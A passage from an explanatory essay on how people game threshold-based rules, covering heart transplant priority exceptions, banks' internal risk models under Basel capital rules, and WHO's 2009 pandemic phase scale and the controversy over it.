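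The high approval rate may mean that boards are lax or that hospitals submit only good cases. Refused patients were somewhat less ill than approved ones on a 50-point risk score (a median of 36 against 39), so the boards seem to distinguish between cases a little. The share of a hospital's patients with an exception request ranged from none to all, with a median of 25.9%. Very small programmes may account for some of the extremes, but local habit probably matters too. OPTN's rules provide for reporting hospitals that transplant patients on refused requests, but there are no public data on whether any hospital has faced consequences.

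### Are the exceptions justified?

At the top levels, exception patients usually die on the waiting list less often than other patients at the same level, which suggests that they are less urgent. *Use of exception status listing and related outcomes* (2023) found that the risk of dying or leaving the list was 0.60 times as high for status 1 patients with exceptions as for standard status 1 patients, though the estimate was imprecise (0.37 to 0.99). An earlier analysis, cited in *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution* (Fatma, Patel and colleagues, 2026), put the risk 51% lower at status 1 and 61% lower at status 2.

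*Variability in Status 1 Exception Practices and Candidate Outcomes* reports that status 1 rose from 7.1% of listings in 2018 to 14.4% in 2024, while status 1 listings by exception rose from 2.3% to 9.8%. Exceptions account for the whole increase, since subtracting them leaves standard status 1 listings almost flat, at 4.8% in 2018 and 4.6% in 2024. The exception patients were less likely to leave the list because of death or deterioration.

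Coemans and colleagues came to a more favourable view. They followed 17,116 patients listed between November 2018 and December 2022 and calculated how fast patients at each level died or became too ill for a transplant, relative to patients at status 6:

| Status | Standard criteria | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Exception patients at status 1 had a lower risk of death than standard patients at the same status, but three times the risk of standard patients at status 2, so moving them down a level would have grouped them with much lower-risk patients. At statuses 3 and 4, exception patients had a higher risk than standard patients at the same status. Coemans and colleagues concluded that high-priority exceptions are appropriately placed.

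These results conflict less than they appear to, because the critics compare exception patients with others at the same level, while Coemans and colleagues also compare them with the level below. Exception patients at status 1 can be less urgent than the rest of status 1 and still too urgent for status 2. But if two thirds of the exceptions at a level are very urgent and one third are not, the group will still look well placed on average.

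Fatma and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, looked at the individual patients behind the average. They used the US candidate risk score (US-CRS), which uses blood test results and whether a patient is on certain devices to predict death on the waiting list, with a maximum score of 50. At status 1, 33% of exception patients scored below 40, compared with 2% of standard patients. At status 2, the figures were 41% and 19%. The score was useful but far from precise, and it ranked exception patients at these levels about as well as standard patients. Given one patient who died and one who did not, it gave the patient who died the higher score about 68% of the time among exception patients and 72% among standard patients.

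The comparison at status 1 is partly circular because the score adds points for ECMO, and 72% of standard patients at that status were on ECMO, compared with 5% of those with exceptions. Status 2 is a fairer test because most standard patients qualify for it through balloon pumps or pumps inserted through a blood vessel, and the score ignores both. The gap remains at status 2 but is smaller, with medians of 46 and 42.

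A lower risk of death also doesn't prove that a doctor exaggerated. Fatma and colleagues describe patients who are hard to match because they have blood type O, a very large body, or antibodies against many donors. These patients can wait a long time at their standard level, and a doctor may feel that an exception is the only remedy. Exceptions are meant to reflect urgency and benefit, so such requests stretch the rule, but for a reason many people would find fair. The evidence supports the claim that some top-level exceptions go to patients who are less urgent than their level implies. Without the written justifications, nobody can say how many of those requests were gaming rather than honest judgement.

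### Patients the criteria did not fit

Some exceptions help patients whom the scale tends to rank too low because it infers urgency from treatments that don't suit them. Chouairi, Mullan and colleagues (2021) explain in *Impact of the new heart allocation policy on patients* that inotropes and temporary pumps tend to work badly for patients with restrictive cardiomyopathy, hypertrophic cardiomyopathy or congenital heart disease. In restrictive cardiomyopathy the heart muscle is too stiff for the heart to fill properly, in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy the muscle is too thick, and patients with congenital heart disease were born with hearts of an unusual structure. Before 2018 all three groups started at status 2, the lowest of the three levels, and had few ways to move up without an exception. The reform placed them at status 4 and added some specific criteria for moving higher.

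Coemans and colleagues' figures show that the standard criteria still fit these diagnoses poorly. Patients with these diagnoses made up about 3% of those who first entered status 3 by the standard criteria, but 20% of those who entered it by exception. At status 2 the shares were about 5% and 12%. An exception for such a patient changes the level to match the severity, which is the opposite of gaming. However, this defence doesn't cover most status 2 exceptions, because nearly nine in ten went to people with other diagnoses.

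Hospitals also raised these patients' priority without exceptions, by using balloon pumps more often. Chouairi and colleagues compared patients listed before and after the reform and found that balloon pump use at transplant rose from 9.9% to 31.0% in restrictive disease, from 9.4% to 25.2% in hypertrophic disease and from 6.4% to 15.7% in congenital disease. Most patients listed after the reform joined the list at status 4 and were at status 2 when they got a heart. Median waits fell by at least 30% in each group.

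This is probably the clearest sign that doctors chose a treatment to get a higher priority level, because a balloon pump is least likely to help these patients. Chouairi and colleagues suggest this too, though they could not see the doctors' reasons, and some of the patients may have deteriorated until they did need support. If doctors did choose the pump for the priority level, they used an invasive device to get around a flaw in the scale. The higher rank may have been fairer than the one the rules would otherwise have given, but patients had to bear the risks of the pump to get it.

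### Tighter criteria, earlier review and a continuous score

OPTN first tried to improve exception requests by issuing guidance on what hospitals should tell the review board about a patient with a balloon pump or similar device (OPTN, 2020). Exceptions still became more common, and by September 2024, 38.6% of candidates had used one, according to Fatma and colleagues.

OPTN next changed the requirements for the pumps themselves. *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (2023), OPTN's slides for public comment, says the aims include addressing the "substantial increase" in balloon pumps at status 2 and preventing hospitals from crowding the level with another device instead. Under the resulting policy notice (OPTN, 2023), a hospital must show that it started inotropes and that they failed to stabilise the patient before either a balloon pump or a pump threaded in through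 a blood vessel can qualify the patient for status 2. It must meet similar requirements to extend the status.

This makes an unnecessary pump harder to justify, and because the rule covers both devices, hospitals can't avoid it by switching from one to the other. It may also delay a pump for a patient who needs one immediately, though the slides mention different criteria for emergencies. White and colleagues' data end in January 2023, too early to show any effect. A hospital that can no longer qualify a patient with a pump can still request an exception, so a fall in pump use alone would not show that the rule had worked.

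Ahn and colleagues want boards to review exceptions before patients get the higher level, noting that only 1.1% of patients died or deteriorated while awaiting board review. That figure may understate the risk of the change, because these patients already had the higher level and a quarter of them received hearts within days. More might die if they had to wait lower on the list.

A national board began reviewing non-standard exceptions for liver transplants in advance in 2019. Ahn and colleagues report that decisions became faster and approvals rarer, with no effect on deaths on the waiting list. A national board for children's heart transplants has had less effect on the number of exceptions. *Utilization of Exception Requests After Implementation of the National Heart Review Board* found that 35% of children still entered the list by exception, and that the board approved nearly all requests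 that followed its guidance. However, variation between hospitals fell. For adults, Fatma and colleagues suggest a quicker fix of ranking exception patients just below standard patients at the same status.

A larger reform would replace the six levels with a continuous score. *Development and validation of a risk score predicting death without transplant* (Zhang, Narang and Jasseron, 2024) presented the US-CRS for this purpose and called the existing levels "susceptible to manipulation". The liver system has made a similar change. It once judged severity by whether a patient was in intensive care, on a general ward or at home (Dale, Cheng and colleagues, 2024, *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*), but since 2002 it has used a formula based on blood tests. OPTN considered a score for hearts before the 2018 reform but dropped it because it would have taken too long to develop and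 the technology for supporting patients was changing fast.

Fatma and colleagues would go further by giving separate points for blood type, body size and other barriers to a match, so that doctors would not need to present those problems as urgency. They would still keep an exception route for patients whom the score misjudges.

Doctors have less control over a score based on bilirubin and kidney function than over one based on pumps, and a score without sharp levels gives them no single threshold to aim for. But the US-CRS still gives points for ECMO and surgically implanted temporary pumps, so some of the incentive to use these devices to raise a patient's priority would remain. Its accuracy was also measured on data from years when the score didn't affect who got a heart, so doctors had no reason to treat patients with it in mind.

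## Banks that calculate their own risk scores

A large bank designs the test that produces its own risk score, as AI developers do when they assess their own models. This gives it more freedom than a transplant doctor, who can choose the treatment that determines a patient's priority. If the test rates the bank's loans as safe, the bank can hold less capital.

Capital here means the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders. If a bank lends €100 million and €8 million of that is capital, it can lose up to €8 million and still repay its depositors and other lenders. Deposit insurance and bailouts pass part of any very large loss on to other people, so banks tend to hold less capital than would be good for everyone else, and regulators therefore set a minimum.

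### From a chance of default to an amount of capital

Most countries base that minimum on the Basel rules, agreed by a committee of central banks and supervisors in Basel, Switzerland. The bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight, adds up the results, and must have capital worth at least 8% of the total. The risk weights therefore help determine whether the bank meets the 8% threshold.

The first version of the rules, from 1988, had only a few risk weights. Loans to companies had a weight of 100%, whether the company was solid or struggling. Struggling companies pay more interest, so the rule gave banks a reason to prefer riskier borrowers.

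The second version, Basel II, let banks choose between two approaches. The standard approach kept the 100% weight for companies without an external credit rating. Under the model-based approach (formally, the "internal ratings-based approach"), a bank estimates the chance that each borrower will default within a year, and a formula in the rules converts the estimate into a risk weight. Regulators allowed this because they wanted capital requirements to match risk more closely and banks to manage risk better, and because banks already had detailed information about their borrowers. Regulators also set the formula to require slightly less capital on average, to compensate banks for the cost of building the models.

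Here is the calculation for an unsecured loan of €10 million to a company without a rating:

| Estimated chance of default | Risk weight | Capital required (8% of the weighted loan) |
|---|---|---|
| Not used (standard approach) | 100% | €800,000 |
| 0.54% | 76% | about €610,000 |
| 0.38% | 65% | about €520,000 |

If the bank's estimate drops from 0.54% to 0.38%, the bank needs about €90,000 less capital, even if nothing about the borrower has changed.

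Every small drop in the risk estimate reduces the capital a bank must hold, so there is no cut-off for individual loans to bunch around. A density test like the one that exposed the manipulation in Colombia would not detect manipulation here. Researchers have to compare the estimates with actual defaults, or with another bank's estimate for the same borrower.

### Two approaches inside the same banks

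*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) makes both comparisons for Germany, which introduced Basel II in 2007. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 chose the model-based approach. These were mostly very large and accounted for about half of the loans.

The 45 banks had to switch their loans in groups, such as loans to small firms or to a particular industry, and each submitted a plan for doing so over a period of up to five years. A supervisor had to approve the model for each group, and the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. Once a group had switched, the bank could not take individual loans back out. For several years, each bank therefore reported estimates both for loans whose capital requirements depended on them and for loans whose requirements did not.

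Behn and colleagues compared those estimates with the share of loans that defaulted over the following year:

| Year | Model-based: predicted | Model-based: actual | Standard: predicted | Standard: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.53% | 3.05% | 2.65% | 2.57% |
| 2009 | 1.93% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.48% |
| 2010 | 1.99% | 2.30% | 2.64% | 1.73% |
| 2011 | 1.74% | 2.51% | 2.39% | 1.88% |
| 2012 | 1.60% | 2.13% | 2.37% | 1.93% |

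The estimates were too low every year for loans where they determined capital. Models are based on past data, so the financial crisis could explain a poor forecast in 2008, but these estimates were still too low during the recovery. The same banks' estimates for their other loans were about right in 2008 and too pessimistic afterwards.

The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of firms, so the study also looked at firms that borrowed from two of these banks at once, where only one bank had switched the loan to the model-based approach. Both banks estimated the chance that the same firm would default in the same year, and the bank whose capital depended on its estimate put that chance 22% to 29% lower. The €10 million loan example above assumes that the median estimate of 0.38% was 29% too low, which would make the right figure about 0.54%.

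Banks might also have first switched the groups whose models made them look safest. Behn and colleagues think this would have been difficult, because supervisors held back models that performed poorly. The approved models were slightly better than the others at predicting which firms would default. They ranked borrowers fairly well but underestimated the overall level of risk.

### What the interest rates suggest

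Banks charged more for loans they reported as safer. The average interest rate was 8.8% on loans under the model-based approach and 7.9% on the others. This suggests the people who priced the loans knew about risks that the reported estimates left out. The German credit register does not record interest rates, so the researchers worked them out from repayment patterns and company accounts. They could do this for only a small part of the sample.

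The gap also appeared between loans to the same firm in the same year, at 1 to 2 percentage points. This comparison is harder to interpret. A firm's chance of default is the same whichever bank lends to it, so the higher rate can't mean the firm was riskier. The loans may have differed in length or other terms, and there were only 1,677 observations.

But the result does count against one innocent explanation, which is that each bank's model contains unintentional errors and each bank lends most to the firms whose risk its model underestimates. The reported estimates would then be too low without any intent to mislead. But a bank that sincerely believed a firm to be unusually safe would probably have offered it a lower rate, and these banks charged higher rates.

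### Where the underestimates were largest

If banks were underestimating risk to lower their capital requirements, we would expect the largest underestimates where this lowered the requirements most. That is among the safest borrowers, for whom a small drop in the estimated risk cuts the risk weight sharply. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans into four equal groups by estimated risk. In the safest group, the banks predicted that 0.06% of loans would default, and 0.53% did, about nine times the prediction. In the riskiest group, defaults were only 1.2 times the prediction.

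Some of this pattern would appear even if banks estimated risk honestly, because sorting loans by an imprecise estimate puts many loans whose risk was underestimated by chance into the "safest" group. But chance errors should also make the estimates in the riskiest group too high on average, and they were too low there as well.

Two other findings are harder to attribute to chance. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates for the same firm in the same year, and so did banks that earned more of their income from lending. In the quarter of loans from the best-capitalised banks, the underestimation disappeared and even reversed. The larger of these banks gave slightly higher estimates, which fits the pattern less neatly.

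The underestimation was concentrated in new loans. Under the model-based approach, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated 2010 defaults by about 1 percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. There was no such difference among loans under the standard approach. When an existing loan switched to the model-based approach, its estimate did not change significantly, so banks don't seem to have simply lowered the estimates for their old loans. Estimates can include judgements about matters such as the quality of a firm's management, and Behn and colleagues suggest that banks had less reason to record bad news once it raised their capital requirements.

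The study's evidence favours gaming over honest error, because honest errors should not be larger at banks that are short of capital. The study does not accuse the banks of fraud, and its evidence can't show how much of the gaming was deliberate. A bank could get the same result by being quick to fix models that overstate risk and slow to fix those that understate it.

On a rough calculation, the banks would have needed €80.3 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans if the formula had used actual default rates. Using their own estimates, they needed only €45.6 billion.

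### Why supervisors did not catch it

A supervisor who checks one model at a time sees very few defaults. Suppose that a model covers 1,000 loans and predicts that 0.4% will default, when the true chance is 0.6%. The supervisor should expect 6 defaults instead of 4, but chance alone typically moves the number by about 2 in either direction, so a year with 6 defaults proves nothing. Across 50,000 such loans, the prediction would be 200 defaults and the likely result about 300. Chance would typically move that number by only about 14, so the error would be obvious. (The numbers are invented.)

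Researchers could pool five years of loan data from 45 banks, while supervisors examined hundreds of models separately and did not see the interest rates. Behn and colleagues say their results are also consistent with supervisors being too close to the banks, and they have no evidence to settle which explanation is correct.

### Different banks, the same loan

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, studied large loans that several banks had made jointly. They used data from a US regulatory programme that collects each bank's own risk estimate for its share of such a loan. The data covered 15 very large banks and 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, they measured how far a bank's estimate was from the median of all the estimates reported.

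Some banks consistently estimated lower default risk than others. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, while another's averaged 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. A capital ratio one percentage point lower went with an estimated chance of default about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap in default estimates between banks with little capital and banks with plenty reached about 1 percentage point, which could change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by as much as a third.

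Plosser and Santos tested whether banks that like risk both hold less capital and worry less about borrowers. They followed each bank over time and found that its risk estimates tended to be lower when its capital was lower. The link was stronger for privately owned firms, about which there is less public information to contradict the bank. The estimates of banks with less capital were also worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged, although that result rests on only eight banks. A taste for risk would not obviously produce any of these patterns.

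The study did not compare the estimates with later defaults, so it can't show which banks were right. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital, although they had reason to choose models that would favour them later. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), reports the same main findings.

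The two studies seem to disagree about which loans' risk banks underestimate most. In Germany it was that of loans to the safest firms, while in the United States the link between underestimation and low bank capital was strongest for loans to the riskiest firms. Both sets of researchers say their result is what they would expect if banks were trying to save capital, which should make us a little wary of that argument. Part of the difference is probably due to units. The German comparison of banks lending to the same firm used percentage differences, and the American one used percentage points. Cutting an estimate by a fifth takes 1 point off a 5% chance of default but only 0.02 points off a 0.1% chance.

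### The case for letting banks use their own models

The standard approach is very crude. Only 0.1% of the firms in the German data had an external credit rating, so nearly all the others would have got the same 100% weight. A uniform weight is difficult to game in this way, but it also gives a bank no capital relief for choosing a sound company over a failing one.

The German evidence partly supports the defenders of internal models. The approved models ranked borrowers reasonably well, and banks that adopted the model-based approach increased their lending most to firms with low estimated risk, as regulators had intended. But those were also the firms whose defaults the models underestimated most, so the banks held less capital against loans that were at least as risky as the rest.

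Defenders also argue that building the models made banks better at managing risk. Neither study tests this directly, and a bank could use its models well for its own decisions and still understate its risk to its supervisor. The studies also do not show that the public would have been better off without the models. Banks that adopted them increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, and Behn and colleagues do not weigh the value of that credit against the risk of lower capital.

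Supervisors could build the models instead. Behn and colleagues expect this would reduce the bias but doubt it would solve the problem, because banks would adapt their lending to whatever the official model missed. The evidence seems to me much stronger against letting a bank's estimates lower its required capital without limit than against using the estimates at all.

### A floor under the models

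In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on changes that are now usually counted as part of Basel III. They include a higher minimum for each estimated chance of default, stricter rules for making the estimates, and an output floor, which requires a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the standard approach would give.

Take a bank with €100 billion of company loans, all of which have a 100% weight under the standard approach. The floor is €72.5 billion, and 8% of that is €5.8 billion:

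| Total according to the bank's model | Capital without the floor | Capital with the floor |
|---|---|---|
| €80 billion | €6.4 billion | €6.4 billion |
| €60 billion | €4.8 billion | €5.8 billion |
| €40 billion | €3.2 billion | €5.8 billion |

Without the floor, a bank that replaced the first model with the third would save €3.2 billion of capital. The floor reduces that saving to €0.6 billion, no more than the bank would save with the second model. This gives the bank less reason to look for a favourable model.

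The floor does this without any check on whether a bank's model understates risk. If the true figure is €95 billion and a bank reports €80 billion, the floor has no effect. If another bank's loans are safe enough to justify €40 billion, it must still hold capital against €72.5 billion. That bank could replace some of its safe loans with riskier ones that pay more, and it would need no more capital until its model's total exceeded €72.5 billion. The 1988 rules had the same problem on a larger scale.

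The German figures give a rough idea of how much the floor might have helped. With a 100% weight, the roughly €1,003 billion of unsecured loans would have required about €80.2 billion of capital, almost exactly the €80.3 billion that the formula would have required with actual default rates. A floor of 72.5% would have required about €58.2 billion. The banks' estimates required €45.6 billion, so the floor would have closed a little over a third of the gap between that and the €80.3 billion. The real floor applies to each bank's total assets, so this is only an illustration.

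Supervisors still need to look for bad models. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review of internal models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. Penalties might also help. Plosser and Santos note that the rules set no specific penalty for a model that performs poorly, and argue that banks need a reason to report unbiased estimates.

The European Union began phasing in the output floor in January 2025. The floor is 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. Until the end of 2032, EU law lets banks use a 65% risk weight in the floor calculation for an unrated company if they estimate its chance of default at 0.5% or less. This concession makes the floor depend partly on the estimates it is meant to limit and creates a sharp cut-off at 0.5%. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority has set January 2027 as the start date, with the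 full 72.5% due in 2030.

The United States has not finished its version of the rules. Its largest banks already have to meet the minimum under both the standard approach and their own models, which limits how much they can gain from a favourable model. A 2023 plan would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 20%, but the banks fought it, and in March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed changes that would instead cut the requirements by about 4.8%, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. As of October 2026, the Federal Reserve aimed to finish the rules by the end of the year.

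## The 2009 influenza pandemic and a scale that did not measure severity

In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) ranked new influenza viruses on a scale of six phases, which measured how far a virus had spread but not how ill it made people. A new virus that caused mostly mild illness reached the top phase within two months of its discovery, and some governments bought far more vaccine than they used. Critics accused WHO of changing its definition of a pandemic so that it could declare one.

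### Six phases of spread

WHO published its first pandemic plan in 1999 and revised it in 2005 and again in April 2009. A committee of outside experts later reviewed WHO's handling of the pandemic. Its report, WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), sets out the phases as they stood in 2009:

| Phase | What had to be happening | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No known human infections with an animal influenza virus | Countries write and rehearse their plans |
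| 2 | An animal virus has infected people | As for phase 1 |
| 3 | Occasional cases or small clusters, with too little spread between people to sustain an outbreak | As for phase 1 |
| 4 | Enough spread between people to sustain outbreaks in a community | Affected countries try to contain the virus; others get ready |
| 5 | Sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region | Affected countries carry out their pandemic plans; others get ready |
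| 6 | The same, plus sustained outbreaks in a country in another region | As for phase 5 |

None of these phase descriptions mentions deaths or hospital admissions. A higher phase meant that a pandemic was more likely, from "uncertain" in the lowest phases to "in progress" at phase 6. Many people would have expected a scale more like the one for hurricanes, where a higher number means a stronger storm. There were also more phases than responses, and the committee called the structure needlessly complex.

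Phase 6 had large consequences because of decisions governments had already made. About three quarters of countries had pandemic plans when the outbreak began. *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010), a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, describes "sleeping contracts" for vaccine that several European governments had signed with manufacturers, to take effect when WHO declared a pandemic. Klaus Stöhr, who ran WHO's pandemic planning until 2007, said the planning had always assumed a severe event, and that phase 6 was meant to make governments start their plans "whether they thought it was urgent or not".

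### From the first cases to phase 6

The first cases appeared in Mexico in February and early March 2009, and health officials attributed them to the end of the ordinary flu season. By 6 April, La Gloria, a Mexican pig-farming community of about 2,600 people, had recorded 444 cases of flu-like illness. Two children in southern California fell ill in late March and recovered. On 23 April, laboratories in Canada and the United States established that the same new H1N1 virus had infected the patients in Mexico and California. By then, Mexico had nearly 1,000 suspected cases, including 59 deaths.

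Margaret Chan, WHO's Director-General, convened an Emergency Committee by telephone on 25 April. The committee advised her that the outbreak was a public health emergency of international concern, the formal alert under the International Health Regulations, but that the pandemic scale should stay at phase 3. WHO posted its revised phases on its website the same day.

WHO moved to phase 4 on 27 April and to phase 5 on 29 April, when there were 148 confirmed cases in nine countries. Chan discussed the move to phase 5 with only three officers of the Emergency Committee, who agreed with her that the outbreak had technically already met the criteria. WHO's Review Committee later criticised her for not consulting the full Emergency Committee.

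The move from phase 5 to phase 6 took six weeks. China, Britain, Japan and about a dozen other governments urged WHO to be very cautious because they feared a premature declaration would cause panic. *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza* (Doshi, 2011) reports that WHO briefly considered adding a severity index to the phases but decided it would be too complex. On 11 June, with confirmed cases in 74 countries, Chan declared phase 6.

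France and Poland responded very differently to WHO's pandemic declaration. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine, later cancelled 50 million of them, and had vaccinated 5.7 million people by March 2010. Flynn puts France's final vaccine bill at €365 million, with 25 million doses left that would expire by the end of the year. Poland refused the manufacturers' terms, under which the government would be responsible for all side effects and pay up to two or three times the price of ordinary flu vaccine. The declaration applied equally to both countries, so the trigger rules that led to the spending were those that governments had written into their own plans and contracts.

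### A mild virus on a scale for deadly ones

The planners had mainly been worried about H5N1, an avian influenza virus that killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from one person to another. They could take the severity of an H5N1 pandemic for granted but did not know whether the virus would start to spread between people, so a scale that measured spread suited them well. The table below applies the 2009 criteria to H5N1 and to the pandemics of the past century, and gives fatality figures from WHO's Review Committee.

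| Virus | Share of patients who died | Spread between people | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 | About 60% of confirmed cases | Rare | 3 |
| 1918–19 pandemic | 2–3% | Worldwide | 6 |
| 1957 and 1968 pandemics | Less than 0.2% | Worldwide | 6 |
| 2009 H1N1 | Very small; most patients recovered within a week | Worldwide | 6 |

Spread matters because the number of deaths is the number of people infected multiplied by the share who die. But a virus that infects a billion people will kill 20 million of them at a fatality rate of 2% and 200,000 at a rate of 0.02%, and WHO would have put it at phase 6 in either case. The 2009 virus was a new, milder type of case. It spread widely, which planners associated with disaster, but it was not as severe.

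The planners' main response, containment, also suited H5N1 better than H1N1. Because H5N1 spread so poorly, they hoped to stop an outbreak at its source with antiviral drugs, quarantine and travel controls. They estimated they would have at most three weeks to do this, and WHO kept three million courses of an antiviral in reserve for it. H1N1 reached several countries within days. When the Emergency Committee recommended phase 4 on 27 April, it also advised that containment, the main response listed for that phase, was no longer possible.

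The planners had some reason to expect a new virus to be dangerous, since few people should be immune to it. In 2009, however, many older people seem to have had some protection because related viruses had circulated decades earlier. Doshi argues that the planners paid too much attention to 1918 and H5N1 and too little to the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968. His criticism is hard to dismiss, because those were two of the twentieth century's three pandemics.

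By August 2010, laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths from the 2009 virus, and the true number could be much higher because many people died without being tested. This count is not directly comparable with WHO's estimate of 250,000 to 500,000 seasonal flu deaths a year, which also covers deaths without a positive test. In the United States, 87% of those who died in the pandemic were under 65, and a child's risk of death was about seven times as high as in an ordinary flu season.

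A severity scale might have made matters worse in April. Mexico's 59 deaths among nearly 1,000 suspected cases suggested that about 6% of patients were dying, but nobody knew how many other people had caught the virus and stayed at home. If there were another 99,000, the real figure would have been about 0.06%. The early hospital data were also alarming. Of 899 patients admitted to Mexican hospitals by 1 June, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. As late as August, a council of scientists advising the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, roughly five times the later estimate. Governments had to order vaccine before they knew how severe the pandemic would be. Keiji Fukuda, WHO's adviser on the pandemic, argued that a moderate pandemic with plenty of vaccine was better than a severe one with too little.

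That is a good defence of the early orders, but a weaker one for the following winter, when there was much better evidence that the disease was mild and WHO was still at phase 6, the top of its scale. The criteria allowed WHO to leave phase 6 only when the amount of influenza fell, so it could not lower the phase in response to evidence that the illness was mild.

### Did WHO change the definition?

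Since 2003, the top of WHO's web page on pandemic preparedness had described influenza pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO removed the phrase on 4 May 2009, after a question from a CNN reporter. A later version of the page stated that pandemics could be mild or severe. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and former member of the Council of Europe's assembly, argued that WHO could declare a pandemic only because it had changed the definition and lowered the threshold. Flynn thought there was clear evidence of a change and called its timing "highly inappropriate".

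WHO replied that the phrase had never been part of its formal definition and had been on the website for some months. Doshi found that it had been there for more than six years and matched the descriptions in other WHO documents. But he also found that WHO had never formally defined pandemic influenza. WHO declared the pandemic under the criteria for phase 6, which did not depend on the web page.

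The dates are also evidence against the charge. WHO posted the phase criteria on 25 April, nine days before it edited the web page, and had already used them to move to phase 5 by the time of the edit. Flynn dates the new criteria to May, which makes the two changes look like one. The edit could not have changed the threshold, but it did hide how much the virus differed from what WHO had led people to expect. WHO's Review Committee concluded that WHO had invited suspicion by making the change without notice or explanation and by being slow to admit its part in the confusion.

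A less well-known change may have mattered more. According to an analysis that Doshi cites, the 2009 virus would not have counted as a pandemic virus under the 2005 plan, because other H1N1 viruses were already circulating and it was therefore not a new subtype. The 2009 criteria required only a new reassortant, a virus with a new mixture of genes from different viruses. If that analysis is right, the virus qualified because of the revision, which came two days after laboratories had matched the Mexican and Californian samples.

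However, WHO had begun the revision in November 2007 and had published a draft for comment in October 2008, months before the first Mexican cases. The draft drew more than 600 comments. To show that WHO tailored the rule to the virus, a critic would need evidence that someone inserted the new wording in April 2009, which Doshi does not allege. He uses the difference to show that people chose the criteria, a fact WHO had obscured by calling them "hard to bend".

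### Advisers with undisclosed interests

Manufacturers had a great deal to gain from phase 6. Flynn cites a JP Morgan estimate that H1N1 vaccines would earn them US$7 billion to US$10 billion in profit in 2009. The manufacturers did not choose the phase, so the question is whether they influenced the people who did.

*WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), an investigation for the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, reported that key scientists who advised WHO on pandemic planning had done paid work for companies that stood to gain from the guidance. WHO had never publicly disclosed this. A BMJ editorial, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu* (2010), cites an expert who wrote WHO's guidance on antiviral drugs while being paid by Roche, the maker of the antiviral Tamiflu. Most of the experts had disclosed such ties elsewhere. Time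 (2010) reported that WHO also kept the names of the Emergency Committee's 16 members secret and told the journalists that this protected the members from industry pressure.

These findings are serious, but they mostly concern guidance that experts wrote before the pandemic, including advice that countries consider buying drugs and vaccines. A financial tie shows that someone had a motive but does not show that the tie changed the advice. The investigation suggested that the ties had influenced WHO's recommendations but gave no direct evidence, as Medical Xpress (2010) pointed out.

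The Council of Europe's assembly adopted a resolution based on Flynn's report in June 2010. The report found "grave shortcomings" in the openness of WHO's decisions and complained of wasted public money and unjustified fear. Flynn treated undue influence as a possibility that could not be checked because of WHO's secrecy. His position was more careful than that of the 2009 motion behind his inquiry, which was titled "Faked pandemics".

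WHO's Review Committee had access to WHO's internal documents and interviewed its staff and advisers. It reported "no evidence of malfeasance" and no sign that companies had influenced the decisions or tried to. Five members of the Emergency Committee and one adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest, but WHO thought none serious enough to exclude them. WHO published these interests, with the members' names, only in August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over. The Review Committee criticised the secrecy and called for WHO to disclose names and interests when it appoints members.

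This is only partly reassuring. WHO itself had set up the review, and the chair of the Emergency Committee was at first a member. Flynn objected to the overlap, and the chair later left the review. Internal documents would probably reveal an instruction to declare phase 6 for a manufacturer's benefit, but they would be much less likely to reveal that years of paid lectures had made an expert a little too enthusiastic about antivirals.

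The timing of the declaration is better evidence because it doesn't depend on whether the review was independent. If WHO had wanted to trigger the vaccine contracts, it would have had little reason to wait six weeks. According to the Review Committee, WHO waited until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable, which is a stricter test than the written criteria. Many governments wanted the delay. Holding a case below a threshold to avoid the response it would trigger can also be gaming, though the delay may have been ordinary caution about incomplete data.

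The record therefore supports the charges that WHO built its scale badly and failed to disclose its advisers' interests. It gives little support to the charge that WHO manipulated the definition to allow the declaration. The earlier guidance may still have been subtly biased, but that would have affected governments' stockpiles more than the timing of the phase 6 declaration.

### Separating spread, severity and response

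The Review Committee recommended fewer phases and a separate measure of severity. In 2013, WHO issued interim guidance that replaced the six phases with four: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. These phases describe the global situation, while each country bases its response on its own risk assessment. A country with mild cases and empty hospital beds can therefore wait while a country whose hospitals are filling up acts.

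The change means that much less depends on a single WHO decision, but it relies heavily on national health services. When WHO surveyed countries for the 2011 review, only about 10% of those that replied had fully built the capacities the Regulations require for detecting and responding to outbreaks. A government without good data of its own may still follow the global phase. The guidance also does not prevent a government from signing another contract that takes effect when WHO declares a pandemic.

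The Review Committee proposed that WHO and its member states measure the severity of every flu season in the same way, with numerical definitions of "mild", "moderate" and "severe". WHO later introduced a method that separately rates how easily the virus spreads, how ill it makes people, and how much strain it puts on health services and society. Countries can now compare a new virus with earlier seasons instead of relying on memories of 1918. Early ratings will still be uncertain because mild cases are missing from the data in the first weeks.

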